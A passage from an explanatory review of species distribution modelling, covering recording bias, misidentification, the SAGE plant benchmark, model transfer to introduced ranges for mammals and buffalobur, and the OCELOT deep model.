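Suppose a plant grows in 40 of 100 visited cells and volunteers record it in 10 of them. Of the 90 cells without a record, 30 contain the plant, so a third of the "absences" are false, while none of the recorded presences are. If volunteers are equally likely to find the plant in every habitat where it grows, a model can still rank the habitats correctly, but its estimate of how many cells contain the plant will be a quarter of the true number. If they find it in half of the occupied meadows but only a quarter of the occupied woods, meadows will look twice as suitable as equally occupied woods.

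Repeated visits can help separate overlooked species from absent ones, as in the occupancy models that ecologists use with camera traps. But repeated visits cost more than single ones, and some absences are temporary. According to the tick study, the conditions ticks need vary with weather and season, so one unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a site has no ticks.

### Wrong names and wrong places

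Misidentification adds false presences to the data, and it does the most harm to rare species. Suppose volunteers see a common sedge 1,000 times and report it as a rare one 2% of the time, which gives the rare sedge 20 false records. If it also has 20 correct records, half of its records are wrong, and the model will mix the two species' habitats. The common sedge loses only 2% of its records. Target-group background points don't solve this problem, because the false records still have the wrong species name.

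Databases also use different names for the same plant. Arens and colleagues matched all names to one world checklist and allowed only tiny spelling differences. They discarded some synonyms to avoid merging distinct plants.

A correctly identified species can still have the wrong coordinates. Some databases place a record at the centre of a country or at the museum that holds the specimen. Arens and colleagues removed such records, along with any whose stated uncertainty exceeded 1 km, the size of their grid cells. They kept records with no stated uncertainty, so some errors probably remain. *Global Potential Distribution and Climatic Niche Dynamics of the Invasive Alien Weed* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) accepted uncertainties of up to 100 km on a grid with cells of about 10 km, so a record could be about ten cells from where the plant grew.

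Position errors matter more on steep terrain. On a plain, the climate 5 km away is nearly the same, but on a mountainside that rises 500 metres per kilometre, an error of 1 km can change the temperature assigned to a record by about 3 °C. GBIF also deliberately blurs the locations of some sensitive species, which may include the ones that most need an accurate map.

### The SAGE benchmark

SAGE tests presence-only models against real absences. Arens and colleagues trained models on 89.8 million GBIF records of 5,771 plant species and tested them on 53,336 vegetation plots where botanists had listed the plants, setting aside a fifth of the plots for tuning. The models used 52 features: 19 for climate, eight for soil, 16 for terrain and nine for human influence. For each species, the team used only data from its native range. Including the whole world would have inflated the scores, because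 even a poor model can predict that a Moroccan plant is absent from Siberia.

The benchmark describes the data for each species with two numbers. Sampling effort is the share of 1 km cells in its range that have a record of any species in the benchmark. Relative prevalence is the share of those visited cells that have a record of the species itself. Together they give

cells with a record = sampling effort × relative prevalence × cells in the range

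Suppose two plants each have a range of 100,000 cells and records in 200 of them. If people have visited 2,000 cells in the first plant's range, sampling effort is 2% and prevalence is 10% of visited cells. If they have visited 40,000 cells in the second plant's range, sampling effort is 40% and prevalence is 0.5%. The first plant seems common, but most of its range is unexplored. The second is either rare or easily overlooked. A model may do much better on one plant than on the other, although they have the same number of records.

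Arens and colleagues split the species at the median of each number and compared five single-species methods with neural networks that model all species together. The table gives ROC-AUC on a scale where 50 means random guessing and 100 is perfect. MaxEnt is a widely used method for presence-only data.

| ROC-AUC | All species | Sparse sampling, low prevalence | Sparse sampling, high prevalence | Dense sampling, low prevalence | Dense sampling, high prevalence |
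|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt | 84.5 | 84.7 | 82.8 | 86.6 | 83.8 |
| Random forest | 85.9 | 86.6 | 84.3 | 87.7 | 85.0 |
| Neural network, first version | 83.3 | 82.3 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 83.8 |
| Neural network, final version | 85.8 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 87.9 | 84.9 |

Between the first network and the final one, the team merged records within each 1 km cell, limited the influence of species with many records, enlarged the network and changed the loss function. The new loss gave rare species more weight and used only target-group background points. Most of its benefit came from the background points. In a separate comparison, the network scored 80.1 with random points, 85.5 with target-group points and 84.5 with both.

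Merging records also removes contradictory labels. If one volunteer records an oak in a cell and another records a fern there, the unmerged fern record counts as an absence of oak, so the network is trained on the same environment both with and without oaks. After merging, the cell contains both species. Merging raised the overall score by 0.7 points but slightly lowered it for species in densely sampled ranges.

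The final network improved most on the first in thinly sampled regions such as South America and Africa, probably because of effort bias. Random background points fall in much the same places as the records where observers have visited most of the land, but in thinly sampled regions nearly all of them fall in unvisited areas. A network trained on those points learns that remote places are unsuitable, a mistake that target-group points prevent.

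These gains are evidence for bias correction more than for deep learning. The random forest already used merged records and target-group points, and it outperformed the final network across the undersampled tropics. On average, the network led by only 0.2 points in densely sampled ranges and trailed by 0.1 points in sparse ones, although Arens and colleagues conclude that neural networks do better for species that people seldom record. On a second metric, based on precision and recall, the random forest scored higher overall, 86.9 to 85.4.

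Fourcade is more doubtful about thinning, which has a similar purpose to merging but removes records that are close together. Fourcade found no best distance to leave between records and concluded that thinning never improved a model enough to make it accurate. In one strongly biased case, thinning left very few records. Losing records mattered much less for SAGE, which still had 4.1 million locations after merging.

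The SAGE scores are weak evidence of how well the models would work in a new region, because the team did not remove training records near the test plots or even in the same cells. The plots also contain false absences. The median plot covers 100 square metres, one ten-thousandth of its cell, so a plant missing from the plot may still grow elsewhere in the cell. When the team gave more weight to cells with a larger surveyed area, the scores fell slightly and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

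### Frost and elevation

A model transfers better to new regions if its features affect the organism directly. Suppose a shrub dies where the coldest month averages below −5 °C, and temperature falls by 6.5 °C per kilometre of elevation. In a region where that month averages 8 °C at sea level, the shrub can grow at elevations up to 2,000 metres. A model trained there could learn either limit, −5 °C or 2,000 metres, and score equally well in that region.

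In a colder region where the month averages 1.5 °C at sea level, the shrub's real limit is 1,000 metres. The temperature model predicts this limit correctly, but the elevation model places it 1,000 metres too high. Elevation is a proxy for frost, and the two regions have different amounts of frost at the same elevation. This is concept shift, and more records from the first region would not correct it.

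SAGE provides both features that affect plants directly, such as the minimum temperature of the coldest month, and proxies, such as elevation. It also includes roads and population density, which affect plants but also indicate where volunteers go. Coordinates are proxies too. Linnenbrink and colleagues warn that proxies often cause overfitting when the training sites are clustered.

Even a direct feature can mislead if the grid is too coarse. A 10 km cell may contain a valley that averages 10 °C and a ridge that averages 2 °C. If the cell's average is 6 °C, a plant that grows only in the valley appears to tolerate 6 °C, and the model may predict it on a 6 °C plain that is too cold for it. *The archaeology of climate change* cites evidence that models can transfer less well when developers coarsen detailed layers to match climate data. A finer grid helps only if the records' coordinates are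 equally precise.

The climate data should also match the years of the records. In *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling*, Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev (2025) modelled the field gentian in Norway and Sweden. They trained their models on records from 2003 to 2018 with the average climate of those years, then tested them on records from 1994 to 2002 with climate averaged over 1984 to 2002. Dividing the training data by time as well as place brought only modest benefits, perhaps because the climate had changed little. Liu and colleagues used climate averages for 1970 to 2000 but included records from iNaturalist, which began in 2008. If a place has warmed since 2000, their model links a plant that arrived recently to a colder climate than the one it lives in.

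### Mammals in new parts of the world

Introduced species provide a natural test of whether models work in new places. In *Global Patterns of Niche Changes in Alien Mammals*, Biancolini, Broennimann and colleagues (2026) used climate models for 193 mammals, each trained only on the species' native range. They tested each model wherever the species had established itself after introduction, counting each of the world's 11 zoogeographic realms separately, which gave 337 tests.

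| Median score | Native range | Introduced range |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (0.5 is guessing) | 0.949 | 0.660 |
| True skill statistic (0 is guessing) | 0.794 | 0.411 |
| Continuous Boyce index (0 is guessing) | 0.944 | 0.267 |

The true skill statistic is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The Boyce index measures how strongly presences concentrate in the places the model rates most suitable.

The median AUC was 0.66, so Biancolini and colleagues are generous in describing the transfer as generally good. Their best evidence is a median sensitivity of 98%, so the models rated as suitable nearly all the places where the animals had settled. A border agency that wants to know where a species could survive may care most about this figure. Median specificity was only 63%, so the models also marked many unoccupied places as suitable.

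Some of those places may be suitable, because introduced mammals often haven't had time to spread. In the median case, they were missing from 77% of the climate niche they occupy at home. The test counted suitable places they had not yet reached as absences, which lowered the scores. Spread into climates that a species doesn't occupy at home was less common. In 79 of the 337 cases (23%), at least a tenth of the introduced population's niche lay outside the native one, and the models did worse in those cases.

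The native scores are probably too high, because the team split cells from range maps at random and many test cells had neighbours in the training data. The test also left out climates that don't occur in the native range, which include some of the hardest cases.

*Predictive ability of a process‐based versus a correlative species distribution model* points out that a species in another region may meet entirely new competitors and enemies as well as a different climate. It contrasts its own large losses in predictive performance with a drop in AUC of only about 0.10 in an earlier study, which trained plant models on surveys from the 1930s and tested them in the same region in 2005.

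### A North American weed in China

Buffalobur (*Solanum rostratum*) is a toxic weed from North America that has spread to Europe, Asia and Australia. Liu and colleagues trained a model on 3,871 North American records and tested it in four invaded regions. A climate is "novel" if at least one climate variable lies outside its North American range.

| | Records | Records in novel climates | Boyce index |
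|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Eastern Europe | 76 | 0% | 0.822 |
| Western Europe | 126 | 9% | 0.623 |
| China | 434 | 79% | 0.166 |
| Australia | 31 | 0% | 0.061 |

The model did well in Russia and Eastern Europe, where the climate resembles parts of North America, and failed in China. About 75% of the Chinese study area has a climate not found in North America, and almost the same share of the Chinese records comes from those areas, so the weed does not seem to avoid such climates. Where China has a North American climate, the weed occupies nearly the same conditions as in its native range.

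Liu and colleagues call the Chinese result a genuine biological shift, but it could mainly reflect a lack of training data. The weed may always have been able to live in these climates but had no opportunity to do so in North America. They acknowledge that they cannot tell existing tolerance from recent evolution with their data. Either way, reweighting the North American records would not help, because none of them come from such climates.

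A model can score poorly even in a familiar climate, as happened in Australia. The weed's population there is small and recent, and 31 clustered records are too few for a reliable test. When the team trained a model on records from all regions, the Boyce index rose to 0.999. But the test records were a random 30% of the same data, so this score is not evidence that the model would work in a country the weed has not yet reached.

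### Simple, flexible and deep models

Within the native ranges that SAGE covers, flexible models had a small advantage. The random forest scored 85.9, compared with 84.0 for a regression with simple curves. Too little and too much flexibility both lowered scores. The regression scored 63.7 under the strongest penalty on complexity. A related method that fits smooth curves scored 80.5 with the least smoothing, 84.0 with an intermediate amount and 82.9 with the most.

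Predicting in a new region can be harder for both kinds of model. If the warmest training site averages 25 °C, neither has any data for a site at 30 °C. A random forest gives that site the same prediction as one at 25 °C, other things being equal. A regression continues its curve, which may fall plausibly or rise to an absurd value. Researchers often choose simpler models as a precaution. *Assessing the Transferability of Species Distribution Models*, a study of three invasive plants, doubled MaxEnt's default penalty on complexity. Biancolini and colleagues used a small model with 200 trees but did not compare it with a more flexible one.

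OCELOT is the largest deep model so far, trained on about 2 billion GBIF records of 100,000 species. It uses coordinates and the AlphaEarth embeddings that crop researchers also use. To reduce effort bias, van Merriënboer and colleagues made the chance of drawing a location for training proportional to the square root of its number of records. A location with 10,000 records is therefore 100 times as likely to be drawn as one with a single record, instead of 10,000 times. This worked better than weighting locations by their number of records or weighting them all equally.

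The team withheld blocks of land about 9 to 600 km across and scored how well the model ranked the withheld locations for each species. A random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The second column shows how often the model's local species frequencies helped an image classifier name the right species at familiar kinds of location.

| Features | Score on withheld blocks | Correct species, familiar locations |
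|---|---|---|
| Climate | 0.062 | 85.3% |
| Coordinates | 0.076 | 86.2% |
| Coordinates and climate | 0.083 | 86.3% |
| Embeddings | 0.090 | 85.1% |
| Coordinates and embeddings | 0.115 | 86.4% |
| All three | 0.115 | 86.5% |

Adding embeddings to coordinates made almost no difference at familiar locations, but it raised the score by 51% on the withheld blocks, and by 68% for the largest blocks. A study of SINR, an earlier deep model, had concluded that environmental features add little to coordinates, but it tested this only in well-recorded places.

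A score of 0.115 is still low, perhaps partly because the test uses GBIF records and counts a species as absent wherever nobody has reported it. The team also withheld only a tenth of the blocks for testing, so most test blocks have training data next to them. The test therefore resembles filling gaps in a map more than moving to a new continent, where the same embeddings failed badly for some crops. Van Merriënboer and colleagues did not test a random forest or MaxEnt on the withheld blocks, so it is unclear how much deep learning contributed.

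OCELOT can also help identify animals in photographs and sound recordings. It estimates each species' share of the records at a place, and the user can adjust a classifier's output to these local frequencies with the Bayes correction from the fox example. The correction assumes that people and cameras encounter the species in the same proportions. If a deer is active mainly at night, volunteers may seldom report it while a camera photographs it often, and the correction would then make the classifier worse. OCELOT also gives the same frequencies all year, so it cannot account for migration.
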